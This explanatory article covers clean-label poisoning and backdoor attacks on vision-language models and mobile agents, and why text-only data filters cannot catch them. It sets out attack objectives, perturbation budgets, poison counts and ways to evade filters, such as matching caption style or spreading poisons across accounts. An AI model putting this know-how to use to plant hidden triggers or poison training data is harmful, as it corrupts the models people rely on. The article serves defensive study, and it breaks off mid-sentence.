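# Why text-side data filters cannot detect poisons that live in image pixels

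## How image-text training data is screened

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers train VLMs on image-text pairs, many of them gathered from the web or from datasets published by other groups, and screen the pairs before training. Much of this screening checks only the text. A clean-label image poison exploits this by combining text that truthfully describes what a person sees in the image with small pixel changes that make the model process the image as something else.

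### One example on its way through a model

Visual instruction tuning is fine-tuning a VLM on examples that each contain an image, an instruction and a response. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, with a model called LLaVA. In one of their examples, the image is a photograph of people loading luggage into a car in an underground garage. The instruction is a question about what type of vehicle the image features, and the response is that it is a black sport utility vehicle.

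The photograph goes first to the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers) that the language model takes as input. As Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts*, many encoders cut the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and produce a vector for each. The vector an encoder assigns to an image or a text is called its embedding. Similar content should have similar embeddings, so the embeddings of two car photographs should be closer to each other than either is to the embedding of a photograph of oranges. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption nearby embeddings.

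The encoder's vectors differ in length from the language model's word vectors, so a connector converts them. In LLaVA the connector is a single matrix W that multiplies the encoder's output Z, so the language model receives H = W·Z. Newer connectors are often small neural networks, but they are still a tiny part of the whole model. *Xuanwu* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a content-moderation VLM with about 4 million parameters in the connector, 304 million in the encoder and 1.7 billion in the language model.

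The language model then gets the converted image vectors and the instruction as one sequence, and training pushes it to predict the response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The quantity that training raises is

p(response | image, instruction) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | image, instruction, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th token of the response. Nothing in this formula tests whether the response is true of the photograph. If the encoder's vectors resemble those of a car and the response says "car", training strengthens that link. If the vectors resemble those of a bicycle and the response still says "car", training strengthens that link instead.

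Liu and colleagues kept the encoder frozen, so its weights never changed during training. They trained the connector alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then the connector and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples. In *Shadowcast*, a study of poisoning attacks on VLMs, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) call a frozen encoder typical of visual instruction tuning. But Zhang and colleagues froze theirs only in the first of five training steps and updated the entire model in the other four. When the encoder is both frozen and public, anyone can download it and work out in advance which vectors a picture will produce during training.

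A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the responses in LLaVA's tuning data, working from captions and the coordinates of objects in each picture. The text in a tuning set can therefore be fluent and accurate even though the model that wrote it never processed the images.

### Poisons, triggers and truthful labels

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines poisoning attacks as attacks during the training stage of a machine-learning algorithm. Some degrade the whole model, which developers can usually detect from its ordinary performance metrics. Others change the model's answers only to particular inputs without affecting its general performance, so they are much harder to notice.

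A backdoor is a poison that stays dormant until an input contains a trigger. NIST traces the idea to a 2017 experiment in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The resulting classifier assigned the attacker's label to any image with the patch. Other poisons need no trigger and act on ordinary inputs. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, the attacker wants a VLM to mistake a check-engine light for a low-fuel light when a driver asks about an ordinary photograph of the dashboard.

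In that task, the attacker wants the model to mistake the check-engine light (the original concept) for the low-fuel light (the destination concept). The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the trained model gives the answer the attacker wanted.

The attacker must also choose the text for each poisoned picture. In a dirty-label example, the text does not match the picture. A photograph of a check-engine light might be paired with a sentence about low fuel, a mistake anyone can see by looking at both. In a clean-label example, the picture shows a low-fuel light and the text correctly describes it, but the attacker has made faint changes to the pixels that bring the encoder's output close to its output for a check-engine light.

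Attackers keep those changes faint by setting a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe such limits as the common way to keep an alteration imperceptible. Xu and colleagues used a budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

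"Clean-label" is an older term whose meaning has shifted a little. NIST uses it for attackers who control training examples but not their labels, as when someone submits a file to a threat-intelligence service and antivirus software supplies the label. The attacker in *Shadowcast* also writes the text and chooses to keep it true, so an image-text pair counts as clean-label if the text matches what a person sees in the image. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work. Xu and colleagues argue that clean labels are still worth using in fine-tuning, because fine-tuning sets are usually of much higher quality than pretraining data and a mismatched pair would be easier to spot.

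### A filter is a score and a threshold

Most automatic screening scores each example and removes those on the wrong side of a threshold. In *Trust the Model* (2025), for example, a small VLM rates image-caption pairs for safety and for how well the image and caption match. The filter keeps only pairs rated 9 or higher, which left about 3,500 of 20,000.

A filter's recall is the share of poisons it removes, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean examples it removes by mistake. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 100 poisons, and a filter removes 60 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 clean examples. Its recall is 60% and its false-positive rate is 5%. Nearly nine in ten of the examples it removed were clean, and 40 poisons remain. The remaining poisons matter because Xu and colleagues report successful attacks with as few as 50 poisoned examples.

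Setting the same filter to remove more examples tends to raise both its recall and its false-positive rate. It might catch 90 of 100 poisons but also remove 2,970 of 9,900 clean examples, which is 90% recall at a 30% false-positive rate. Recall therefore means little without the false-positive rate. Even discarding 30% of the data at random would catch 30% of the poisons on average.

Curators of real datasets also have to trade false alarms against misses. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025), a corpus of 24 million training examples from more than 200 public sources, counted two images as near-duplicates when the similarity of their embeddings reached 0.95. This threshold wrongly matched some charts that shared a template but contained different numbers, and it missed some hand-drawn duplicates. *MONET* (2026) describes a dataset for image generators whose curators ran several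 detectors of sexual or otherwise unsafe images and dropped any image that at least one detector flagged. They accepted some false alarms in order to miss fewer unsafe images, and removed 1.19 million images in this step.

### What recent pipelines check

Several VLM projects from 2025 and 2026 describe their screening in enough detail to show what data each step examines. Besides *FineVision* and *Xuanwu*, they include *Bee* (2025), an open training corpus; the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of VLMs; and *MMVistaReason* (2026), a recipe for training VLMs to reason.

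| Step | Reads | Meant to catch | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity score | Text | Garbled or illogical text, poor titles | Zhang and colleagues |
| Rules on repetition, empty or incomplete text | Text | Malformed instructions and responses | Wiedmann and colleagues; *Bee*; *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| Language-model ratings of relevance and formatting | Text | Off-topic or badly written answers | Wiedmann and colleagues |
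| Checks on file, size or shape | Image | Corrupted, tiny or badly cropped pictures | Wiedmann and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; *Bee* |
| Unsafe-image detectors | Image | Sexual and other prohibited content | Zhang and colleagues; *MONET* |
| Image hashes or embeddings | Image, against other images | Duplicates, leaked test images | Wiedmann and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; *MMVistaReason* |
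| CLIP matching score | Image and text | Text unrelated to its picture | Zhang and colleagues |
| VLM judge | Image and text | Instructions that do not fit the picture | *Bee*; Wiedmann and colleagues |

The top three rows are text-side filters, which screen examples using only their text. Perplexity, for instance, measures how unpredictable a passage is to a language model. For the ratings in *FineVision*, a language model scored every question and answer from 1 to 5. Of these exchanges, 97.2% got a 4 or 5 for formatting, and more than 85% did for relevance. The relevance prompt contains the question and the answer but no picture, so if the question was about the type of vehicle, an answer that called a red bicycle a black SUV could score as well as a correct one.

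Two more ratings in *FineVision* concern the image. One measures how much a question depends on visual information, which a judge can largely determine from the wording. The other measures how well the image supports the question, which requires looking at the image.

None of the four scores worked well as a filter. Models trained on the higher-scoring part of the corpus generally did no better than models trained on all of it, so Wiedmann and colleagues published the scores with the data and left others to find uses for them. They limit this finding to their own prompts and note that other projects did gain from selecting data.

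A developer could also use the same sort of judge to check the training text for signs of an attack. A language model used this way is a language-model auditor. The *FineVision* prompts do not include this check. Their lowest marks are for irrelevant or unintelligible answers and corrupted text.

Each of these projects has at least one step that processes the images, and some have several, but each step looks for a different fault. File checks find images that will not open. Unsafe-image detectors respond to what an image depicts. Duplicate searches are corpus-level checks, meaning they compare each example with many others in the dataset instead of judging it alone, but they look only for copies.

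The steps that process image and text together come closest to examining the relation between them, which is what a poison exploits. But their designers had fairly obvious mismatches in mind. *Bee* gives the example of an instruction to "solve the function problem" paired with a picture of oranges. A check like that might well catch a dirty-label poison, but the image in a clean-label poison matches its text, at least to a person.

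One step in *Xuanwu* does alter fine pixel detail. Zhang and colleagues apply a low-pass filter to some images, smoothing the sharpest variation between neighbouring pixels and removing between 1.5% and 7% of the high-frequency content. They do this to help the model learn to focus on outlines and not on the noise that image generators leave behind. Their paper often uses the word "adversarial", but it refers to spam images that the finished model should recognise, such as those with distorted watermarks or hidden advertising text.

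The other projects describe similar aims. Wiedmann and colleagues want consistent quality and safety. *Bee* targets noise in open datasets, and *MMVistaReason* targets both noise and redundancy. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists quality, reliability and ethical integrity. These goals are sensible for people assembling millions of examples from uneven sources, because broken files and bad captions are much more common than planted examples.

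Quality filters do not look for poisoned examples. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on filtering out multimodal poisons, treats an example's quality and its malicious influence on training as different targets, because a poisoned pair can look entirely plausible by itself. Methods that do look for poisons have mostly relied on poisoned examples being unlike the rest of the data. NIST reports that this kind of cleaning works better against backdoors when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the training set, and less well when the attack is stealthy.

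## How a truthful caption and an altered image form a poison

Shadowcast, an attack that Xu and colleagues published in 2024, poisons a VLM's training data with true captions and images that look normal. In its Trump-to-Biden task, the attacker wants the VLM to answer "Joe Biden" when someone shows it a photograph of Donald Trump and asks who the person is. Trump is the original concept and Biden is the destination concept. Each poisoned training pair consists of a faintly altered picture of Biden and a caption that correctly names him, and none includes a photograph of Trump.

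The attacker can add pairs to a dataset that someone else will use for visual instruction tuning, but has no influence over the training itself. The attacker needs pictures of both men, which are available through a web search, and a copy of the model's vision encoder, but not the connector or the language model.

### A caption that is true and still useful

The caption has to match the picture, so that a person who checks the pair finds nothing wrong, and it has to name Biden. A description such as "a man in a suit at a podium" would be accurate but would not teach the model to connect the picture with the name. Xu and colleagues therefore used one model to describe each picture and another to reword the description so that it mentioned Biden.

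One of the finished captions describes Biden as the current US president, giving a speech at a podium in a suit and tie. Another describes him in military uniform with a sword, looking rather like Napoleon. On its own, the second caption sounds like a planted falsehood, but it accurately describes the picture it is paired with.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) describes an earlier, cruder kind of attack on image-text models, in which the poisoned image and its text do not match. The paper reports that a defence applied before training can stop these poisons because of the mismatch.

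### Two distances

The attacker computes the poisoned picture by solving this problem:

minimise ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂ over x_p, subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖_∞ ≤ ε.

Here x_d is the clean picture of Biden (d for destination), x_o is a photograph of Trump (o for original), and x_p is the poisoned picture. F is the vision encoder, so F(x_p) is the embedding of the poisoned picture. The symbol ‖·‖₂ stands for the straight-line distance between two embeddings, and ‖·‖_∞ stands for the largest difference between two pictures in any single colour value. Xu and colleagues set the perturbation budget, ε, at 8/255.

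The formula uses two different distances. It minimises the distance between the embeddings of the poisoned picture and the photograph of Trump, while a constraint keeps the poisoned picture's pixels close to those of the picture of Biden.

If a colour value in the clean picture is 120, the attacker can set it anywhere from 112 to 128 in the poisoned picture. A picture of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 such values, and the attacker can adjust each one separately. Random changes of this size would mostly cancel out in the encoder, so the attacker uses optimisation to search for changes that add up.

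Xu and colleagues adapted this objective from clean-label attacks on image classifiers from 2018 and 2019. Nightshade, a tool for poisoning image generators, uses a similar idea. With LLaVA-1.5's encoder, making each poisoned image took an average of 86 seconds on one graphics card, so making 50 would take a little over an hour.

### Why training ties Trump's embedding to Biden's name

The language model receives only the encoder's converted output, never the pixels. With a single matrix W as the connector, as in the original LLaVA, the inputs for the poisoned picture and for the photograph of Trump satisfy

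‖W·F(x_p) − W·F(x_o)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖,

where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch any vector. If the two embeddings are close, the language model's two inputs are close as well. Its output probabilities generally change gradually as its input changes, so when training makes "Joe Biden" more likely after the poisoned picture, it also makes "Joe Biden" more likely after the photograph of Trump.

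The pair looks clean-label to a person but is dirty-label in embedding space. Training on it has much the same effect as training on a photograph of Trump captioned with Biden's name. The effect also extends to photographs of Trump that the attacker never used, because the encoder gives pictures of the same man similar embeddings.

It may seem odd that a few dozen examples can outweigh thousands of clean ones. In their paper on TraceGuard, Li and colleagues give a useful piece of the explanation. Training moves a layer's weights a small step against the gradient, which is the direction in which the error on an example rises fastest. For a linear layer, the overlap between the gradients of examples i and j is

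⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ = ⟨hᵢ, hⱼ⟩ · ⟨δᵢ, δⱼ⟩,

where h is the layer's input for an example and δ is the gradient of the error at the layer's output. Shadowcast's poisons should score high on both factors. Their inputs resemble one another because all of them imitate photographs of Trump, and their output gradients resemble one another because all the captions push toward the same name. Their effects therefore accumulate, while the clean examples are about many different things and few of them bear on Trump's face at all.

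Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that supports this account. They kept the share of poisons fixed and varied only how strongly each poison tied the original concept to the destination concept. Shadowcast succeeded in 10% of tests at 20% of full strength, in 55% at 55% strength, and in 97.2% at full strength. When they removed every poison from the training set, the rate was 0.17%. So success depends on both the number of poisons and how well the alteration to each picture works.

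### How few poisons were enough

Xu and colleagues ran their main tests on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 successor to LLaVA. They kept the encoder frozen and tuned the model for one pass over 3,500 clean image-description pairs mixed with 5 to 200 poisons. They then showed the tuned model 200 new photographs of Trump and asked who the person was. An answer counted as a success for the attacker if it mentioned Biden but not Trump.

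With 30 poisons, less than 1% of the data, the attack success rate was above 60%. With 50, it was above 95% for Trump-to-Biden and above 80% for the check-engine-light task. LLaVA-1.5 processed its training data in batches of 128, so even with 50 poisons, an average batch contained fewer than two.

The poisoned models scored about as well as a model tuned on clean data on GQA and VizWiz, two standard tests of answering questions about images. A developer who ran only those tests before release would have no reason to suspect anything. The attack also worked when users reworded the question, and it mostly survived image compression and random cropping during training.

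An attacker might not know which encoder the developer will use. Xu and colleagues tested this case by poisoning LLaVA-1.5 with poisons made using two other VLMs, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, which differ from it in encoder, connector and language model. These poisons were weaker but generally still worked, and adding more of them raised the success rate in every case except the junk-food task (described below) with poisons from MiniGPT-v2. Xu and colleagues think the poisons probably still worked because alterations that mislead one vision model are known to often mislead others.

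The figure of 50 poisons comes from experiments with a dataset of 3,500 pairs, so it may not apply to larger datasets. If the proportion of poisons matters most, an attacker would need about 2,250 to have the same effect on the 158,000 instruction examples used to train the original LLaVA. If the absolute number matters more, fewer might be enough. The experiments used only one size of clean dataset, so they can't show which matters more.

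### Persuasion with true captions

A VLM writes free text, so the destination concept can be a way of describing something rather than just a name, as in what Xu and colleagues call a persuasion attack. One task uses photographs of hamburgers and fries as the original concept and healthy, nutritious food as the destination concept. In another, the original concept is children playing video games and the destination concept is activities that are good for physical health.

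The training captions are again true of their pictures, and none recommends a hamburger. One picture shows a meal with avocados, tomatoes and zucchini, and its caption calls the meal healthy and mentions fibre and vitamins. Another shows a platter of fruit and a bowl of almonds, and its caption is similar. For the video-game task, the pictures show children playing soccer, and the captions say that this is good for their health. The nutritional claims are sometimes overstated (one caption calls the vegetables great sources of essential amino acids), but the pictures do show healthy food.

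Xu and colleagues then showed the models photographs of hamburgers and fries and asked whether the food was healthy. The clean model said no, citing the calories, fat and sodium. The poisoned model said yes and described fresh vegetables such as cucumbers and lettuce. This is the expected result of the mechanism, because the hamburger's embedding now leads to text about a different meal. The answers about video games were more mixed. One openly recommended gaming, saying it improves reflexes and hand-eye coordination.

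Judging whether the attack succeeded is harder here than checking for a name, so Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 decide whether each answer matched the destination concept. Human raters agreed with GPT-3.5's judgments on 99% of the 270 answers they checked in each task. The raters also found the poisoned models' answers coherent, although they rated the junk food answers slightly less relevant to the picture.

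The video-game result is weaker evidence than it appears, because LLaVA-1.5 tuned only on clean data already described gaming as good for physical health on about half of the test images. The attack could therefore change the responses to only the other half.

### Shadowcast on newer models

All three VLMs in these experiments date from 2023. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which proposes its own attack and compares it with older ones, includes Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, from 2025, among its four models. Shadowcast succeeded on that model in 57% of image-captioning tests and 65% of question-answering tests.

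Those rates are well below 95%, but the newer model is probably not the reason. In the same experiments, Shadowcast reached only 58% and 64% on LLaVA-1.5, the model on which Xu and colleagues had done much better. Guo and colleagues set a different task, in which the attack had to make the model write "dog" where a picture shows people, a far broader concept than one man's face. They also used the same settings for all the attacks they compared, with far fewer optimisation steps than Xu and colleagues had used.

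Li and colleagues obtained their 97.2% in 2026 with the same 3,500 clean pairs as Xu and colleagues, which makes it a fairly direct replication. The tests by Xu and by Guo cover only open models with about 7 billion parameters. They do not show how many poisons a much larger VLM would need, or how well the attack would work on a model whose encoder the attacker cannot download.

### Choosing concepts and pictures

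Xu and colleagues paired pictures of the two concepts at random when they made their poisons. Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *MP-Nav*, argue that random choices weaken an attack and can even make it fail, because the many clean examples in a dataset dilute the few poisons. Their module, MP-Nav, attaches to an existing attack and makes those choices for it.

MP-Nav chooses a pair of concepts that are already similar in meaning. This probably helps because the embeddings of similar concepts start closer together, so a tiny change in the pixels has to move the image's embedding a shorter distance. MP-Nav also picks the individual examples that should make the most robust poisons. Li and colleagues note that this concentrates the poisons in one visual neighbourhood, so the poisoned pictures resemble one another more than randomly chosen ones would.

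Zhang and colleagues report that MP-Nav significantly strengthens both Shadowcast and AtoB, another poisoning attack on models that handle images and text. In Li and colleagues' tests, MP-Nav succeeded 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than Shadowcast, which was already close to the maximum and left little room for improvement.

Because MP-Nav only selects, whether the text is true depends on the attack it assists. When it is combined with Shadowcast, the captions stay true and the result is still a clean-label image poison. Relying on the selection limits the attacker's choice of target, though. Someone who wants a model to misidentify a particular politician has already fixed the original concept and can only look for a convenient destination concept.

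### Mobile agents and untouched instructions

Shadowcast's captions are true, but the attacker still has to write them. *Poison Once, Control Anywhere* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) removes that step in an attack on mobile agents. A mobile agent is a VLM that takes a screenshot and an instruction and outputs an action, such as opening an app or making a call, along with a written reason. The attack, VIBMA, changes only screenshots, by default within the same budget of 8/255, and leaves the instruction, action and reason in every training example as they were.

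VIBMA differs from the pure case because it is a backdoor, triggered by a small patch, a moving shape or a faint overlay on the screen. In one scenario, the user asks the agent not to call anyone, but the trigger makes it place a call. In another, the user asks what is on the screen, and the agent opens the settings app.

The method also works on gradients where Shadowcast works on embeddings. The attacker first writes down the example that would teach the harmful behaviour directly: a screenshot with the trigger, paired with the harmful action. That example would be easy to spot, so it never enters the dataset. The attacker instead alters ordinary screenshots to minimise

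1 − cos(g_target, ḡ_poison),

where g_target is the gradient from the harmful example and ḡ_poison is the average gradient from the altered ones, whose text is still correct. The value is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. Training on the correct examples then changes the weights much as training on the harmful one would have done. To compute these gradients, the attacker needs the whole pretrained model that the developer will tune, which is more than Shadowcast requires.

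On RICO, a collection of Android screens, the trigger produced the attacker's action in 77% to 95% of tests, depending on the trigger and the action. But these results took many more poisoned examples than Shadowcast's did. Wang and colleagues tested poisoning shares from 10% to 50%, and 10% gave a success rate of about 80%. An attacker who controls even that share of a dataset is closer to being its publisher than an anonymous contributor.

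Some versions of the attack would also be easier to notice because they make the agent less accurate on ordinary screens. On another Android dataset, the agent took the correct step on 93% of these screens when tuned on clean data, but on 69% after the attack that opens the settings app, with a faint overlay as the trigger. Wang and colleagues' three agents build on models from 2022 and 2023, so these numbers do not carry over directly to current models.

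### Existing captions and regenerated pictures

Guo and colleagues define "clean-label" more strictly than Xu and colleagues do, counting only attacks that keep the dataset's original text. They therefore class Shadowcast as a dirty-label attack, because it rewrites captions. Wang and colleagues also put Shadowcast among the attacks that modify text, and mistakenly describe it as an attack on image generators.

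The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the difference can matter in practice. A developer with an earlier copy of a dataset could find Shadowcast's new captions by comparing the two versions, but would find no changes in the text if the dataset were poisoned with CBV, Guo and colleagues' own attack, because it leaves every caption identical.

Like VIBMA, CBV is a backdoor. Its trigger is a faint pattern that disturbs an encoder's output on many different images. The attacker adds this pattern to one image to get a triggered image, x_trig, and then changes a clean training image, x_0, so that its embedding resembles that of the triggered image:

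maximise ⟨φ(x_poison), φ(x_trig)⟩, subject to d(x_poison, x_0) ≤ τ.

Here φ gives an image's embedding, scaled to length 1, and the angle brackets measure how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The function d measures how different two images look, and τ limits that difference. The attacker does not know the developer's encoder, so they use CLIP as a substitute. Training then links the trigger's features with the words of the unchanged caption.

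CBV alters the image with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. At each step, CBV steers the result toward the embeddings of the triggered image and of a text describing it. A mask limits the changes to the part of the picture that matters most for its content, so the background stays the same.

CBV departs from the pure case in a second way, because it is designed to produce a natural-looking picture and does not limit each pixel to a small change. The poisoned pictures scored 0.71 against their originals on SSIM, a similarity measure that gives identical images a score of 1. A person may find nothing strange in the poisoned picture alone but could see a difference when comparing it with the original. The caption stays truthful only if the regenerated region still shows what the caption describes.

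Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data and report success rates of 84% to 88% across four VLMs, in both captioning and question answering. With 2% poisoned, the rate on LLaVA-1.5 was 60%. Clean-label methods from image and video classification never exceeded 15% in the same tests. Guo and colleagues attribute these low rates to the fact that a VLM needs much more of an image's content to write a caption than a classifier needs to output a class.

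Li and colleagues got a very different result when they ran CBV themselves. With no defence in place, it succeeded in only 4.4% of tests. Because the measurements differ so much, CBV's real strength is uncertain, whereas two separate groups have measured Shadowcast's success rate at above 95%.

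## Why no filter that reads only text can separate these poisons

A text-side filter treats two examples with the same caption the same way, whatever their pictures contain. If a clean photograph of Joe Biden and a poisoned one both have the caption "Joe Biden speaks at a podium", the filter has to keep both or remove both. Poison captions are rarely exact copies of clean ones, so how well a filter can separate them depends on how much the two groups of captions differ overall. A standard statistical measure of that difference gives a limit on what any text-side filter can achieve.

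### The limit and its proof

Let P be the distribution of poison texts and Q the distribution of clean texts, so that P(t) is the probability that a randomly chosen poison has the text t. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = max over E of |P(E) − Q(E)|,

where E can be any set of texts, such as all captions that mention a podium. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and 1 if no text could come from both.

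A filter that reads only text amounts to a set R of texts that it removes. Its recall is P(R), the share of poisons whose text is in R, and its false-positive rate is Q(R). Therefore

recall − false-positive rate = P(R) − Q(R) ≤ TV(P, Q),

because R is one of the sets that E can be.

Some filters involve chance, for instance when a language model answers differently on different runs. Let r(t) be the probability that such a filter removes text t. Then

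recall − false-positive rate = Σ r(t)·[P(t) − Q(t)] ≤ TV(P, Q).

The sum is largest when r(t) is 1 for every text more common among poisons and 0 for every other text, and it then equals the total variation distance.

This bound is best known from the debate about detecting machine-written text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used it to argue that detection gets harder as models write more like people, and noted that it holds for any two distributions of text. For a filter to catch 90% of poisons while losing only 1% of clean examples, the distance between the poisoned and clean text distributions must be at least 0.89, out of a maximum of 1.

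A more capable auditor is still subject to the bound. A language model may draw on extensive knowledge of politics, nutrition and earlier attacks, but that knowledge is the same for every caption. Only the text changes between examples, so the auditor is still a function r(t). Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the best possible detector flags a text when P(t) is at least as large as Q(t). This rule reaches the limit exactly, but a developer can't build it without knowing both distributions. A better auditor may therefore come closer to the limit than a crude one, but it can't exceed the limit without information beyond the example's text, such as the image.

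### What equal captions cost a filter

A hypothetical dataset has 3,500 clean pairs, 100 of which show Biden and truthfully say so. An attacker adds 50 poisons with equivalent captions, meaning that any given caption is as likely to occur among the poisons as among those 100 pairs. Any text rule then removes the same expected share of both groups. At a 60% removal rate, the rule removes 30 poisons and 60 true captions on average, and leaves 20 poisons. A stricter or more lenient rule changes these totals, but it still removes an average of two true captions for every poison.

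The same rule looks excellent when measured over the whole dataset, because those 60 captions are only 1.7% of the clean pairs. Deleting every caption that mentions Biden would catch all 50 poisons, and even then the false-positive rate would be only 2.9%. The bound allows this because 3,400 of the clean captions are about something else, so the total variation distance is about 0.97.

But the developer would have to know that Biden is the destination concept. Suppose the attacker picks the concept at random, and each concept's chance of being picked equals its share of the clean captions. If q_k is the share of concept k and Q_k is the distribution of clean captions about it, the average distribution of poison captions is

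Σ_k q_k·Q_k = Q,

which is simply the distribution of clean captions. The distance is now 0, and a rule fixed in advance will on average remove the same share of poisons as of clean examples. Real attackers have motives, so a developer could reasonably guess that politicians are likelier targets than park benches. Acting on that guess would mean deleting true captions about every politician in the dataset.

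Knowing the target helps much less when the destination concept is common. In a second hypothetical dataset, all 3,500 clean pairs show meals, and 3,150 of the captions describe healthy food. The attacker's 50 captions are equivalent to those 3,150. The distance over the whole corpus is 0.1, so a filter with a 5% false-positive rate has a recall of at most 15%. It would discard 175 clean pairs and catch seven or eight poisons at best. More than 40 poisons would remain, more than Xu and colleagues needed for most of their Trump-to-Biden tests to succeed.

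Even 15% overstates the share of poisons a text filter can remove here. The poison captions can't be told apart from the healthy-food captions, so the best available rule uses all 175 of its allowed removals on that group. That removes 5.6% of the group's 3,150 examples and the same share of the poisons, or about three.

### Clues that captions can carry

Both examples assume that the attacker's captions are equivalent to clean captions on the same subject. In practice they might not be, and a filter can use any difference.

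Any filter has to assume something about how poisoned data differs from clean data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make this argument for image classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in a standard training set and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained classifier toward "cat". A clean dataset could also happen to contain many cats in hats, so without assumptions about what clean data looks like, no method can distinguish the backdoor from an ordinary feature. A text-side filter likewise has to assume something about how poison captions differ from clean ones, and the attacker can try to make that assumption false.

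Style is one possible difference, because captioning models have recognisable habits. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had four VLMs caption the same 10,000 images and trained a small classifier to identify which model wrote each caption. It was right 99.5% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to mention lighting, and Gemini 1.5 Pro the camera angle. In follow-up tests with three of the models, accuracy stayed above 90% when another model paraphrased the captions, and was still 93% when only keywords were left. The models evidently differ in both what they describe and how they word it. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for ordinary text, whose source remains identifiable after paraphrasing or translation but is harder to identify after summarising.

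Rewriting can work much better than those results suggest. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier to tell which of seven models wrote a passage about financial risk. Its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 53.1% after paraphrasing, and to 29.0% after a model rewrote the passages in the style of company filings. Guessing would give about 14%. But a classifier trained on the same kinds of rewriting scored above 99%, so the attacker's advantage depends on rewriting in a way the developer has not prepared for. Captions are shorter and more uniform than financial prose, so the exact figures may not carry over.

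How much style helps a filter depends mostly on who wrote the clean captions. If people wrote all of them and a model wrote the poisons, the filter might catch nearly every poison while removing few clean captions. Armstrong's detectors separated machine text from human text almost perfectly even after rewriting, but the task was probably easier because the human passages were extracts from filings and the machine passages were summaries.

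Many clean datasets, including LLaVA's tuning data, are also machine-written, and Tao and colleagues describe model-written captions as a normal part of training image generators. If the attacker's model also wrote, say, 40% of the clean captions, removing everything in its style would also remove 40% of the clean data. An attacker who knows which model and prompt the dataset's publisher used can use the same ones with almost no extra effort and without weakening the poison.

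Persuasion attacks leave a clearer trace, because their captions have to argue for something. For the junk-food task, Xu and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to mention "healthy food", explain why the food was healthy and, where appropriate, bring up protein, essential amino acids, vitamins, fibre and minerals. For the video-game task, they asked it to say that the activity was good for children's physical health and, where appropriate, that the children were focused and having a great time. Few people would describe a plate of vegetables by its amino acids. If 40 of 50 poison captions mentioned them and only 10 of 100 clean captions about healthy meals did, a one-line rule would catch 80% of the poisons and lose 10 clean pairs. (These numbers are invented, but the formula in the captions is real.)

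The attacker could vary the reasons given, or drop the nutritional detail and keep the word "healthy". Toning the captions down further could weaken the attack, since Xu and colleagues warn that a poison can be much less potent if its caption doesn't clearly convey the destination concept. They did not test milder captions, so we don't know how much slant an attack needs. Clarity is less of a problem for Trump-to-Biden captions, which only have to include a name.

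Metadata can reveal a poison's source even when the caption doesn't. A filter that also uses the web address, contributor name or upload date is no longer limited by the distance between poisoned and clean captions alone. The same proof applies to caption and metadata together, but the combined distance can be much larger. If a single account supplied all 50 poisons and only 20 of 3,500 clean pairs, blocking it would remove every poison at a false-positive rate of 0.6%.

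An attacker can hide this clue by spreading the poisons over several accounts or websites. This takes some effort, but it doesn't weaken the attack because the pictures and captions stay the same. The developer may also have incomplete records. Li and colleagues assume in their threat model that nobody can fully verify the source of every example in a large collected dataset.

The topic is the hardest clue to remove, because every Trump-to-Biden poison has to mention Biden. An attacker can vary the rest of the wording, and Li and colleagues tested this against TraceGuard, a filter that compares images as well as text. Rewording alone did not help MP-Nav, the close relative of Shadowcast, and TraceGuard still removed all of its poisons. For another attack, Text-Guided Backdoor, using two alternative phrasings cut the share of poisons removed from 100% to 13% and raised the attack's success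 rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. A third attack, BadCLIP++, evaded the filter almost completely when the attacker varied both images and wording, but its success rate without a filter then fell from 87% to 8%.

Poisons that share a topic are not necessarily easy to spot. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack on text-only models that uses poisons built around chosen topics. In its experiment, three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge screened 100 of these poisons mixed with 5,040 ordinary examples from a mathematics dataset. Most configurations found no poisons. The best still missed most of them and scored 0.378 on F1, which combines the share of poisons caught with the share of flagged examples that are poisons. The poisons looked like normal examples from the same field.

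### One caption or the whole collection

The argument from total variation distance supports the claim that the text of a single example holds no evidence that the example is a poison. It gives much weaker support to the separate claim that the texts of the whole dataset, taken together, hold no evidence of poisoning.

Chakraborty and colleagues explain the difference with a social media account that might be a bot. One post may reveal almost nothing. But if all n posts come from the same source and are independent of one another, the distance between the two possible sources grows with n as

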